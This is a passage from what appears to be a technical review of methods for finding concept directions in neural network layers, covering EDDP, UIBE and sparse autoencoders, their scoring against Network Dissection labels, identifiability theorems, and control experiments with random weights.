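For the baselines, redundancy depends mainly on a threshold the researchers chose. Redundancy equals the number of detectors times the average share of patches each one accepts. For the neurons, Doumanoglou and colleagues (2025) kept Network Dissection's usual share of 0.5%, which would give 512 detectors a redundancy of about 2.6, whatever they detect. The published value of 1.79 is lower, perhaps because the share of accepted patches differs between the images used to set the threshold and those used for scoring.

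The paper's appendix gives a share of 20% for PCA, which would mean a redundancy of about 102. The published redundancy of 10.05 and the figures for the other networks fit a share of 2% much better, so the 20% may be a typo. With either share, PCA's redundancy is high largely because its threshold was looser than the one used for the neurons. A stricter threshold would probably also have raised PCA's precision, since only the highest projections would count.

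Average precision is a better basis for comparison because it depends on how a detector ranks patches. The detector's threshold affects it only by influencing which label Network Dissection chooses. On ResNet18, average precision rises only from 0.43 for the neurons to 0.51 for EDDP-U, while S2 doubles, so some of the gain in S2 may come from giving each detector its own threshold. On Inception-v3 and ResNet50, average precision rises by about 0.2, so thresholds can't explain the whole advantage there.

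NMF was at a different disadvantage because it learned from averages of patch embeddings, while EDDP learned from individual ones. To save computation, the researchers shrank each image's grid of embeddings to 2 by 2 before fitting NMF. For a 7-by-7 grid, each resulting point was an average of 16 patches, which could easily mix sky, trees and road.

Earlier methods based on PCA and NMF usually analyse the images of one class at a time. Doumanoglou and colleagues (2025) applied PCA and NMF to all images together, as they did with EDDP, and acknowledge that this may make PCA and NMF less effective. EDDP usually beat plain PCA and NMF at finding concepts across a whole dataset, but the results don't show that it beats the best methods built on them.

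### The recall problem

Comparing the detectors with supervised directions shows how much the detectors miss. For ResNet18, Doumanoglou and colleagues (2025) used the supervised method of Zhou and colleagues to train one classifier for each label that Network Dissection had given to the 512 EDDP-C detectors. They also tested two modified versions of EDDP-C. One merges all detectors with the same label into a single detector that accepts a patch if any of them does. The other keeps the directions but uses human labels to choose the threshold with the best F1 score.

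| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Average precision | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| EDDP-C | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 50.3 | 37.0 |
| EDDP-C, merged | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 30.8 | 30.8 |
| EDDP-C, thresholds refitted | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.47 | – | – |

EDDP-C is nearly as precise as the supervised classifiers but has only a third of their recall. The comparison favors EDDP because it leaves out every concept that no EDDP detector matched.

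Precision and F1 are calculated over patches, while IoU is calculated over pixels, so a precision of 0.81 does not mean that 81% of the pixels in a typical mask have the right label. Masks enlarged from a coarse grid follow the outlines of objects poorly. If F1 and IoU used the same counts, an average F1 of 0.68 would imply an average IoU of at least 0.52, but the published average for the supervised set is 0.20.

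Refitting the thresholds raises F1 from 0.29 to 0.49, which closes about half the gap to the supervised score. The learned thresholds are therefore much too strict to detect the whole of a labelled concept, as we would expect from the sparsity term. The rest of the gap comes from the directions. Moving a threshold can't change how a direction ranks patches, so average precision stays at 0.47, far below the supervised 0.77.

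Merging detectors with the same label tests whether the objective has split concepts among several detectors. Recall rises to 0.35, and Doumanoglou and colleagues (2025) conclude that detectors with the same label capture different parts of the dataset. The size of the rise is stronger evidence than the rise itself, because a merged detector can never have lower recall than any of its members. Judging by the published S1 and average IoU of the supervised set, the 512 detectors share about 275 labels. If detectors with the same label never accepted the same patch, their recalls would add up to about 0.37 per label. The merged recall of 0.35 is close to this, so the overlap must be small.

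But merging also lowers S2 from 37.0 to 30.8. S2 includes only the best detector for each label, so the merged detectors match the human masks 17% less well than the best single detectors. Some of the detectors must add more errors than correct pixels.

For example, suppose "sky" covers 10,000 pixels, and the best sky detector accepts 2,000 pixels, of which 1,800 are sky. Its IoU is 0.18. Merging it with a detector that accepts 1,000 other pixels, 900 of them sky, raises the IoU to 0.26. Merging it instead with a poor detector that accepts 10,000 other pixels, 800 of them sky, lowers the IoU to 0.13, even though the poor detector also passes the 0.04 threshold and increases recall. Some of the ResNet18 directions that share a label probably detect real fragments of the concept, while others probably have the label only because Broden had no better one.

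### UIBE against supervision

UIBE did better on one score in an earlier comparison with supervised directions. Doumanoglou and colleagues (2023) compared UIBE's 512 directions with 660 supervised ones on ResNet18 and VGG16BN, using only labels for objects and parts. UIBE had a much higher S1 on both networks, but the supervised directions had a much higher S2, especially on ResNet18.

They suggest that supervision is limited to one direction per concept, whereas UIBE can find several. They also acknowledge that each direction UIBE uses for a repeated concept is unavailable for a new one.

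Multiple directions per concept may be part of the explanation, but on VGG16BN even the raw neurons had a higher S1 than the supervised directions. The scoring is a more plausible explanation for this than neurons representing human concepts better than classifiers trained to detect them. Network Dissection gives each neuron or UIBE direction the label that fits it best, while a supervised classifier is scored on the label it was trained on, even if that label is for a small part that the network barely represents. Many neurons can also share an easy label, and each one adds to S1.

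The later comparison with EDDP-C supports this explanation. Its supervised classifiers covered only labels that the unsupervised detectors had already matched, and they had a higher S1 with about half as many detectors. The two comparisons also used different label categories and unsupervised methods, so the choice of labels may not be the only reason for the reversal.

### Concepts without a label

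Some directions may match a concept that Broden does not include. On EfficientNet, only 267 of EDDP-C's 1,280 detectors pass the threshold. Doumanoglou and colleagues (2025) show examples of detectors that fail even though the image regions they accept clearly have something in common. These selected examples show that missing labels can explain some failures, but not how many of the 1,013. Missing labels can also distort the comparison with supervision, because a supervised set contains only labeled concepts.

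To address this, the researchers added a score that needs no labels. It uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, which gives images with similar content embeddings that are close together. For each detector, they take the 100 images on which it is most confident, crop each one to a rectangle around the region the detector accepts, and measure the average distance between the crops' CLIP embeddings. A lower score means the crops are more alike.

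On ResNet18, the average distance is 6.66 for EDDP-U, 7.02 for the neurons and 7.50 for PCA, so the methods rank in the same order as they do for precision. On VGG16 with 384 detectors, EDDP-U and NMF have almost the same precision, but EDDP-U has a clearly lower distance (6.88 against 7.44). This fits the idea that some of EDDP-U's many part detectors respond to specific things that Broden has no labels for.

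A small distance does not always mean a better concept detector. The best images for a perfect "red" detector might show cars, roses and postboxes, which CLIP would probably place far apart. A "red car" detector would score better, so the score may favour the same combined concepts as the sparsity and confidence terms do. A detector for one narrow part of a concept would also score better than a detector for the whole concept. The score uses only the most confident images, so it can't detect low recall.

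The CLIP score and precision can also disagree, although the researchers treat both as signs that a detector responds to a single concept. In the ablations on ResNet18, releasing the perpendicularity constraint raised precision but worsened the CLIP distance from 6.44 to 6.57.

The supervised comparison does not include the CLIP score, so the directions' scores cannot be compared with those of detectors trained on human concepts. Doumanoglou and colleagues (2025) used Broden's annotations and CLIP instead of human raters.

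### Matching groups of latents to annotations

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) raise the same scoring problems because they often split one human concept among several latents. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) propose a test that accounts for this splitting. They studied SAEs trained on embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels. Their annotations list which attributes each image has, such as a bird's striped belly. A latent counts as active on an image when its value is above 0.

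The simplest version of the test finds the single latent with the best F1 score for each attribute. The version they recommend builds a group of latents, one at a time:

1. Choose the latent that best matches the images with the attribute.
2. Remove the images that this latent has already accounted for.
3. Choose the latent that best matches the remaining images, and continue until another latent no longer improves the F1 score of the whole group.

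Suppose images 1 to 6 out of ten show a striped belly. Latent A is active on images 1, 2 and 3, latent B on 1, 2, 3 and 7, and latent C on 4 and 5. Their individual F1 scores are 0.67, 0.60 and 0.50. Taking the two best latents would combine A and B, which together score only 0.60 because B adds nothing except a mistake. The stepwise method chooses A, removes images 1 to 3, and then chooses C. Together A and C are active on images 1 to 5, for an F1 of 0.91. (This example uses F1 at every step, while the recommended version gives precision more weight than recall when it chooses a latent.)

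Groups built this way consistently matched the annotations better than single latents did. The merging test for EDDP combined every detector with the same label, including the poor ones. A stepwise search would leave out any detector that lowered the group's F1 score, so it could better estimate how much of each concept the EDDP detectors jointly cover.

Larger dictionaries have an advantage in this kind of search because they contain more latents to choose from. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

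### Editing one attribute at a time

A latent can match an attribute without representing it. If birds with striped bellies often appear among reeds, a latent for reeds will match "striped belly" quite well. Klotz and colleagues test for this with synCUB and synCOCO, two synthetic datasets of image pairs that differ in exactly one attribute or object. When a bird's belly changes from solid to striped, for example, the latents matched to "striped" should become active and those matched to "solid" inactive.

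A group of latents has state 1 if any latent in it is active and 0 otherwise. Its response to an edit is its state after the edit minus its state before. If the "striped" group switches on in 60 of 100 such pairs and off in 5, its average response is +0.55. If the "solid" group switches off in 50 and on in 10, its average is −0.40. Perfect groups would average +1 and −1. The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore) combines the responses to added and removed attributes into one measure of whether the matched latents change selectively and in the right direction.

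The matching score and TAPAScore tend to rise and fall together, so matches with annotations are useful evidence about what a latent represents. But larger dictionaries match the annotations better, while their latents tend to respond less reliably to the edits. Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

The reeds example suggests one possible reason. A larger dictionary has more latents that happen to co-occur with an attribute, so the search is more likely to include one in the group. If the reeds latent is active both before and after the belly changes, the group's state is 1 both times and its response is 0, even if another latent in the group correctly detects the stripes.

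Network Dissection gives some protection against this error when a label applies to specific pixels. A detector for reeds would have a mask around the bird, so its IoU with the bird's belly would be low. Scene labels cover the whole image, so they don't allow this check. A detector that responds only to beds can pass as a "bedroom" detector, and 236 of the 407 EDDP-C detectors that pass on ResNet18 have scene labels. Editing only the bed out of a photograph of a bedroom would help show whether such a detector responds to beds or to bedrooms.

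## When an objective can recover the true directions

Matches with human labels can show that a learned direction resembles a familiar concept, but not that the network uses it. Several sets of directions may fit the same activations equally well. The objective then cannot identify the network's own set, and the result depends on the starting point or on chance.

Directions are identifiable if the data and a stated list of assumptions leave only one possible set, ignoring order and scale. For example, swapping detectors 1 and 2 gives an equivalent set, as does doubling the length of an encoding direction while halving the concept's strength.

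### Directions in Gaussian data

Suppose that "car" moves an embedding along (1, 0) and "red" moves it along (0.6, 0.8). The two strengths are independent and follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, so the embeddings form an elliptical cloud. Rotating the two strengths by 45° gives the directions (1.13, 0.57) and (−0.28, 0.57), which produce the same cloud. In both cases the first channel has variance 1.36, the second has variance 0.64, and their covariance is 0.48. These three numbers fully determine a Gaussian cloud centred on 0, so even with infinitely many patches we could not tell which pair is right. Rotating by any other angle gives a pair that fits equally well.

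If the activations formed a perfectly round Gaussian cloud, every set of perpendicular directions would give the same distribution of outputs, and so the same sparsity, confidence, usage and margin terms in UIBE's objective. The objective would then not favor any other set of perpendicular directions over the neurons that training starts from.

If the data are instead sparse, with every patch containing either "car" or "red" but never both, the patches lie on two lines. Only the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild all of them with one active direction per patch.

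### What the impossibility result assumes

The best-known negative result is in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018). In a disentangled representation, a change in one underlying factor, such as an object's colour, changes only one number. The paper proves that for any two or more independent factors with a joint density, infinitely many invertible transformations mix every factor into every other and leave the joint distribution unchanged. The original factors and the mixed ones can therefore generate the same images with the same frequencies, so a method that has only the images can't determine which factors are the true ones. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that infinite data would not help.

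The theorem assumes independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also allows the factors to be mixed in any way, however curved, whereas the linear representation hypothesis allows only linear mixing. Suppose that the strengths of "car" and "red" are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A curved transformation can mix them without changing their distribution. With linear mixing, however, the embeddings fill a parallelogram whose sides run along the two concept directions, and no other pair of directions gives that shape. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out recovering concept directions, but it shows that any claim of recovery depends on assumptions about the data.

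Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. Random seeds and training settings seemed to affect disentanglement more than the choice of method did, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify good models without labels. CBE's search for weights avoided this problem by using labels.

### Sparse codes for known directions

The easier of the two kinds of guarantee for sparse data assumes the dictionary is known and concerns whether a patch has only one sparse code (a list of active directions and their strengths).

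A dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) can represent the sky patch from the first example, at (3, 4), as 5 times the third direction or as 3 times the first plus 4 times the second. The patch therefore has a unique code only when codes are limited to one active direction.

In general, suppose that two different codes, each with at most k active directions, rebuild the same patch. Subtracting one from the other gives a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero, so those directions are linearly dependent. The smallest number of linearly dependent directions in a dictionary is its spark, and the code is unique whenever k is less than half the spark. Computing the spark of a large dictionary is extremely hard, but *Uncertainty Relations and Sparse Signal Recovery for Pairs of General Signal Sets* (2011) reviews a simple lower bound of 1 + 1/μ, where μ is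 the coherence. Together, these give the classical guarantee:

k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2.

The three-direction dictionary has a coherence of 0.8, so the bound is 1.125 and only one direction may be active, as the example showed.

For 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, the size of an SAE with eight latents per dimension, the Welch bound given by Shi and colleagues sets a floor for the coherence:

√((4096 − 512) / (512 × 4095)) ≈ 0.041.

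Even a perfectly spread dictionary of this size is therefore covered only up to 12 active directions. The table adds two less ideal cases.

| Dictionary in 512 dimensions | Coherence | Bound on k | Active directions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 directions, best possible spread | 0.041 | 12.6 | 12 |
| 4,096 random directions | about 0.23 | about 2.7 | 2 |
| 660 directions as close as the supervised ones on ResNet18 | 0.70 | 1.2 | 1 |

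The supervised directions are decoding directions, but the dictionary for this guarantee would consist of encoding directions, which may be further apart. If even one pair of encoding directions is only 45.5° apart, the guarantee covers only patches with a single concept.

A dictionary that fails the coherence bound may still have unique and stable codes, because the bound is calculated as if every pair of directions were as close as the closest pair. Random directions in 512 dimensions have a spark of 513 with probability 1, so without noise their codes are unique for up to 256 active directions, although tiny errors could then lead to a completely different code. Shi and colleagues describe a more useful condition called restricted isometry, which requires every small group of directions to be nearly perpendicular. Under this condition, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly in proportion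 to k, whereas under the coherence bound it grows with k².

### Learning the dictionary as well

An SAE has to find the directions and the codes together. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that this can also have a unique answer. Their theorem concerns patches that are exact combinations of at most k out of m true directions, under two conditions:

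- Two different codes with at most k active directions never produce the same patch.
- For every possible group of k directions, the data include k + 1 patches that combine them with random strengths.

Then, with probability 1, any dictionary of m directions that reconstructs all these patches exactly, using at most k directions for each patch, is the true dictionary up to the order and scale of its directions.

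For example, when k = 2, the activations of patches that combine "car" and "red" in varying amounts fill a plane, and those of patches that combine "car" and "wheel" fill another. The two planes meet in a line, which is the direction for "car". An incorrect dictionary would have to reproduce all of these planes, and therefore also the lines where they meet.

The second condition is very hard to meet. With 4,096 directions and 12 active at a time, there are about 4.6 × 10^34 possible groups, so the theorem requires about 6 × 10^35 patches. With 512 directions and two active at a time, it requires only 392,448 patches, fewer than the datasets in this literature contain. But every pair of concepts must occur together, even pairs such as "car" and "tree" that exclude each other within a patch. Fewer combinations may be enough in practice, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

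Real activations also contain noise, and nobody knows the true number of concepts. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the theory to both problems. The recovered directions are correct up to an error that depends on the noise, and the theorem guarantees recovery of more directions when the assumed number is closer to the true number. An SAE with 8 or 32 times as many latents as dimensions could have far more or far fewer latents than there are concepts.

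These theorems describe dictionaries that fit the data, not the training procedures used to find them. Shi and colleagues report mixed results for SAEs. One group proved that a variant of the SAE recovers the true features under a particular model of the activations, while another found that the best solutions of the SAEs it analysed recover them only when the features are extremely sparse.

### Using the encoder's gradients

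Methods that don't rely on sparsity can also separate concepts that often occur together, such as darkness and jack-o'-lanterns. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof et al., 2022) studies a trained encoder whose K-dimensional embedding is a linear, invertible mixture of K true components. It gives four sets of conditions under which a method is guaranteed to find the components. Two of these sets come from classical statistics, one from PCA and the other from independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose readings are statistically independent.

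| Method | Condition on the components | Condition on the encoding directions or the images |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | Perpendicular encoding directions |
| ICA | Independent, at most one of them Gaussian | None beyond invertibility |
| Disjoint mechanisms (DMA) | None | Each component changes different pixels |
| Independent mechanisms (IMA) | None | Components change the pixels in perpendicular ways, with relative strengths that vary between images |

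The two new methods, DMA and IMA, use the gradient of each embedding dimension with respect to the pixels. They also require an encoder whose output does not change when the image changes in a way the components could not have caused.

Suppose one component changes only a bird's wing, another changes only its head, and the two embedding axes hold their sum and their difference. If each gradient has one number for the wing and one for the head, the gradients of the axes are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so both axes respond to both regions. Adding and subtracting the axes gives (2, 0) and (0, 2), which respond to one region each, and DMA selects this pair. IMA cannot distinguish the two pairs using this image alone, because both are perpendicular. In a second image where the wing's gradient is twice as large, the axes have gradients (2, 1) and (2, −1), and only the correct pair, now (4, 0) and (0, 2),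 is still perpendicular.

Leemann and colleagues confirmed the theory on small synthetic images. DMA recovered the components perfectly when each one changed a separate set of pixels. IMA recovered them perfectly when those sets overlapped but the components met IMA's other conditions. Each method failed on the other's dataset, as predicted.

They then trained a classifier with a six-dimensional embedding on Shapes3D, a dataset of rendered objects with six known components, such as wall colour and object shape. The DCI score is 1 when each discovered direction predicts exactly one component and vice versa.

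| Correlation between floor and background colour | Neurons | ICA | DMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.652 | 0.369 |
| Moderate | 0.247 | 0.311 | 0.392 |
| Strong | 0.238 | 0.409 | 0.435 |

ICA is by far the best method when the components are independent, but it loses more than half its score under moderate correlation. DMA is more robust to correlation, but its score never gets close to 1. On four kinds of autoencoder, each tested with three correlated pairs of components, DMA scored highest in 11 of 12 cases, with gains of up to 29% over the embedding's own axes.

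The last experiment used a ResNet50 trained on photographs of birds. One direction that DMA found ordered birds from black to white. This example shows that the directions can be meaningful, but it can't show that they are the true ones, because the true components of real photographs aren't known.

Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that real images rarely meet the conditions exactly. For example, the concepts "red" and "car" are difficult for DMA because both affect the car's pixels. All four results also assume that there are no more components than dimensions, so they don't apply to the large dictionaries that SAEs use.

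### Concepts that affect different observations

In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) study how much can still be recovered without assuming linear mixing. They assume instead that hidden variables, or latents, produce the observed numbers through an unknown, smooth and invertible function. "Diverse" in the title means that different latents affect different sets of observed numbers, which is unrelated to the diversity terms of UIBE and EDDP.

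Suppose that latents 1 and 2 affect one group of observations, and latents 2 and 3 affect another. The main theorem guarantees that a suitable model separates all three latents from one another. If a fourth latent affected the same observations as latent 2, the theorem would not guarantee that the model separates those two. When the pattern of which latents affect which observations is varied enough to single out every latent, another theorem guarantees that the model recovers each one, except for their order and a possibly nonlinear rescaling.

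The theorems require the latents to have a positive density everywhere and the function to be sufficiently nonlinear. The fitted model must also have no more connections between latents and observations than the true process. In practice, this means penalising connections instead of active latents. The true process does not have to be sparse.

In simulations with a few variables, the predicted separations appeared, and the models recovered individual latents well only when the pattern of dependence was diverse. Zheng and colleagues then added the penalty to three existing image-generation methods on three datasets. It raised DCI in eight of the nine cases, for example from 0.48 to 0.58 for one method on Shapes3D, while an L1 penalty on the latents lowered it in seven. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between the three training runs, so the overall pattern is more informative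 than any single gain.

The guarantee does not extend to concept directions in a layer. A linear map from concepts to channels has the same gradient everywhere, so it fails the nonlinearity condition whenever a channel depends on more than one concept. The theorem also excludes the truly sparse codes that SAEs are trained to find, because a concept that is exactly absent from most patches has no density at 0. A typical direction affects nearly every channel, so there is little diversity to exploit.

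### SAEs that arrive at the same answer

Nobody knows the true directions in a trained network, so Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, use a weaker criterion than recovering them. They call an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would produce nearly the same directions and codes, up to order and sign. Disagreement between runs shows that at least one is wrong, but agreement doesn't show that the directions are true, because the runs can share an error.

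They first prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable concept activations. Their construction places four directions in one plane, so that either of two pairs can rebuild any point in it. Two SAEs with identical directions could then represent the same point with different active concepts, as with the sky patch at (3, 4).

Their positive theorem guarantees that the directions and codes of two SAEs nearly agree, with differences that shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does, under four conditions:

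- Both SAEs rebuild almost every activation with a small error.
- The directions active on any two inputs, taken together, are close to perpendicular. This is restricted isometry, but only for combinations that occur in the data.
- Latents occur in varied combinations, so that any latent can be the only one that two inputs have in common.
- The strengths within each combination vary freely.

Nelson and colleagues corrected the last condition and repaired the proof after finding that the original condition was too weak. They found the problem while translating the proof into a computer-checkable form with help from the AI model GPT 6 Astra.

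The second condition combines the directions from two patches, so similar directions make it harder to meet even if no single patch activates both. "Collie" and "spaniel" could therefore weaken the guarantee. The third condition fails if "poodle" is active only with "dog", since any two poodle patches then share both latents. An SAE whose "poodle" latent has absorbed "dog" could meet this condition more easily than a correct one, so agreement between two such SAEs would not mean that they had found the network's concepts.

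The experiments compared a standard TopK SAE with three successive modifications. The first allows negative latent values, the second adds a penalty that pushes directions active on the same input closer to perpendicular, and the third replaces the one-layer encoder with a five-step one. All the SAEs had 4,096 latents for 768 dimensions, with 40 active. The table shows how closely runs agreed, measured by the average cosine similarity of matched directions and by the overlap (IoU) between the sets of active latents.

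| SAE | Synthetic: directions | Synthetic: active latents | Pythia-160M: directions | Pythia-160M: active latents | DINOv2: directions | DINOv2: active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| Negative values allowed | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| With penalty | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| With penalty and five-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

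On synthetic data made from random directions, the final version was almost perfectly stable. The coherence bound covers at most 15 active directions for a dictionary of this size, so the result also shows that the bound is conservative. TopK was at a disadvantage because the synthetic concepts had negative strengths about half the time and TopK latents cannot be negative.

On real activations, the penalty, which targets the theorem's second condition, improved the agreement between active latents on the vision model DINOv2 but reduced it on the language model Pythia. The five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error on both models but the worst agreement. These results do not contradict the theorem, since the errors were still far from zero and nobody verified all its conditions. But we can evidently infer little from the theorem about SAEs at the error levels they reach in practice.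 Nelson and colleagues suspect that the optimisation is mainly responsible.

### EDDP on data with known directions

Doumanoglou and colleagues tested whether EDDP recovers the true directions in patch embeddings they constructed. Each artificial image has two patches, each containing one of three concepts, and the two concepts determine the image's class. Each eight-dimensional embedding combines three random encoding directions, two random distractor directions and a constant offset. A concept's strength lies between 2.75 and 5 where it is present and between 0 and 2.25 where it is absent. The distractors vary between 0 and 5 regardless of the concepts. A small network trained on 3,000 such images classified 96% of test images correctly. They then used EDDP to search for three pairs of directions without labels.

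Each detector matched one concept with an IoU of 1.0, and the signal vectors aligned with the true encoding directions. The detectors' readings differed from the true strengths by 0.06 (root mean square, after removing the average), which is about 4% of the strengths' standard deviation of about 1.45. Without the filter-signal orthogonality term, the error rose to 0.31, or about 21%, and the signal vectors were less accurate.

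The IoU was 1.0 even without that term, so perfect classification did not guarantee an accurate direction. The gap between the two ranges of strengths allows an inaccurate direction to classify perfectly. A reading of "concept 1 plus 0.09 times concept 2" is at most 2.70 when concept 1 is absent and at least 2.75 when it is present, so a threshold between these values classifies every patch correctly. On real networks, a high IoU would leave at least as much uncertainty about the direction.

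Several features of the test favoured success:

- Every patch contained exactly one concept, which is what the sparsity and confidence terms prefer.
- EDDP had the right number of detectors.
- The three concepts and two distractors fitted into eight dimensions, so each detector could ignore all the others completely.
- The strengths of present and absent concepts never overlapped.

The problem was still not trivial, because the encoding directions were not perpendicular, which rules out PCA, and some of their components were negative, which rules out NMF. Doumanoglou and colleagues argue this without running either method as a baseline. ICA would have been a more interesting comparison, because it might have come close to the true directions even though its guarantee does not apply. The guarantee assumes that concept strengths are independent, but with one concept per patch, any two strengths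 have a correlation of about −0.4.

The sparse-coding theorems do not apply to this data either. Absent concepts have an average strength of about 1.1 instead of 0, and the distractors are nearly always active, so all five directions contribute to almost every patch. EDDP succeeded in a setting that none of the theorems covers, but the setting was small and unusually clean.

### Guarantees for the combined objective

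None of these theorems covers the combination of terms that UIBE, CBE and EDDP minimise. The sparse-coding results apply to dictionaries that reconstruct the data, and these methods do not try to reconstruct it. ICA requires independent readings, whereas the sparsity term favours mutually exclusive detectors. Zhang and Boykov's theorem covers a similar combination of terms, but it guarantees a wide margin rather than a true direction. Only experiments therefore support the claim that EDDP recovers true directions.

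UIBE cannot be guaranteed to recover the true directions on all data, because the earlier example with red and white cars and planes is a counterexample. In that example, detectors for combinations such as "red car" had a lower loss with the published weights than detectors for the true single concepts. A larger margin weight reversed the order, but there is no way to choose that weight from unlabelled data.

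Reconstruction would not help in that example, because every concept has strength 1 when present and a single "red car" direction can reconstruct all the red cars. If the strengths of "red" and "car" varied independently, the red cars would fill part of a plane, and no single direction could reconstruct them all. An SAE with enough active latents could then reduce its reconstruction error by separating the two concepts. A sigmoid detector for "red car" could still output nearly 1 on most of these patches, because it discards most of the variation in strength that would reveal the two directions.

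## Tests that separate concepts from artefacts

No theorem guarantees that UIBE, CBE or EDDP finds the directions a network uses, so the evidence has to come from controls. A control repeats an analysis with one factor removed, such as the network's training. If the directions look just as good without that factor, it can't be why they looked good in the original analysis.

### The data alone

A network with random weights preserves much of the structure already present in images. Suppose an untrained layer has two channels that compute red + 2 × blue and 2 × red + blue. A pure blue patch lies at (2, 1) and a pure red one at (1, 2). An unsupervised method could learn a clean "blue" detector from these activations, although the network has learned nothing.

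One test for artefacts is to give a network random weights, run the same data through it, and learn and score directions exactly as before. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models of many sizes and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the two kinds of network had similar automated interpretability scores. These scores measure how well a language model can predict where a latent is active, using a description it wrote from examples.

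Such a score is high for any latent that is easy to describe, so a high average score is not evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned. For example, a latent that is active only on the word "the" scores high in both the trained and the random network, because every word enters the network as its own distinct vector. The latents found in the random network still reflect real differences in its activations, which do distinguish "the" from other words. The trained network may also have more abstract latents that the average score hides.

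The UIBE and EDDP papers do not include this control. Doumanoglou and colleagues (2025) published label counts that provide part of the answer for two networks with 512 channels each. ResNet18 was trained to classify scenes, and VGG16 was trained to classify the mostly object-centred images of ImageNet. The table shows how many detectors passed Network Dissection's threshold in three categories.

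| Category | ResNet18, neurons | VGG16, neurons | ResNet18, EDDP-U | VGG16, EDDP-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 269 | 26 | 236 | 11 |
| Objects | 107 | 169 | 127 | 71 |
| Object parts | 11 | 48 | 10 | 267 |

ResNet18 has about twenty times as many EDDP-U scene detectors as VGG16, although both networks processed the same Broden images and were scored with the same procedure. If the images alone determined which concepts appeared, the counts should be similar. The networks also differ in architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. But architecture alone seems unlikely to explain why ResNet18's detectors match scenes while VGG16's match parts.

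The comparison is weaker evidence for detectors of colours and simple textures, because an untrained network could also separate these. They account for only 30 of the 407 EDDP-U detectors that pass on ResNet18, but the threshold is lenient, so a detector for plain blue might also pass under a scene label such as "ocean".

### The scoring procedure

Network Dissection gives each direction the best match among about 1,200 labels, so even a meaningless direction has many chances to match something. When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated AlexNet's channels, the new axes still matched a fifth as many distinct concepts as the original neurons did. Some of those matches may be genuine, because a random axis can happen to lie near a concept direction. Even so, a learned set of directions has to match more concepts than random axes do.

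Doumanoglou and colleagues (2023) argued that UIBE must beat most random bases, but they did not score random directions themselves. They inferred this because neurons had beaten random bases in Bau and colleagues' experiments and UIBE beat the neurons. Their conclusion is probably right, but the two comparisons used different scores and thresholds, and on VGG16BN UIBE's S2 only roughly matched the neurons' S2.

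A direct test would be to freeze the directions at a random rotation and train only UIBE's two remaining parameters, the shared threshold and the shared margin. This would take little compute, and scoring the result would show how much of UIBE's advantage comes from learned thresholds.

For EDDP, PCA can serve as a rough substitute for a random rotation because it also replaces the channels with perpendicular mixtures of them, though not random ones. The table shows how many distinct labels pass the threshold when each set has as many directions as the layer has dimensions.

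| Network | Neurons | PCA | EDDP-U |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 204 | 63 | 264 |
| EfficientNet | 70 | 38 | 137 |
| Inception-v3 | 138 | 50 | 256 |
| VGG16 | 90 | 38 | 86 |
| ResNet50 | 205 | 46 | 265 |

PCA matches 46% to 78% fewer labels than the neurons do, a smaller drop than the 80% that Bau and colleagues found on AlexNet. EDDP-U matches 2.3 to 5.8 times as many labels as PCA, so chance matches are unlikely to explain most of EDDP-U's labels, even on VGG16, where it does no better than the neurons. PCA's thresholds were looser than the neurons' thresholds, so its results only roughly indicate how many labels random directions would match.

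Doumanoglou and colleagues (2025) compared each signal vector's influence on predictions with that of 100 noise vectors based on shuffled labels. These noise vectors come from real activations, so they are a stricter comparison than arbitrary random directions, which may point where activations rarely occur. But this control tests only influence, so a direction can have more influence than all 100 noise vectors and still mix several concepts.

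In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed some parts of an SAE at or near random values and trained the rest. These partly random SAEs did almost as well as fully trained ones on automated interpretability, on predicting labels from a few latents, and on editing a model's behaviour. On synthetic data with known directions, ordinary SAEs explained about 70% of the variance but recovered fewer than a tenth of the true directions.

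The partly random SAEs were still partly trained. If the decoder's directions are fixed, the encoder can still learn when each latent should be active, and an interpretability score depends mostly on that. Near-equal scores therefore mean that a good score is little evidence for the decoder's directions, not that training an SAE achieves nothing. For this reason, subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, as Klotz and colleagues do, is a sensible precaution.

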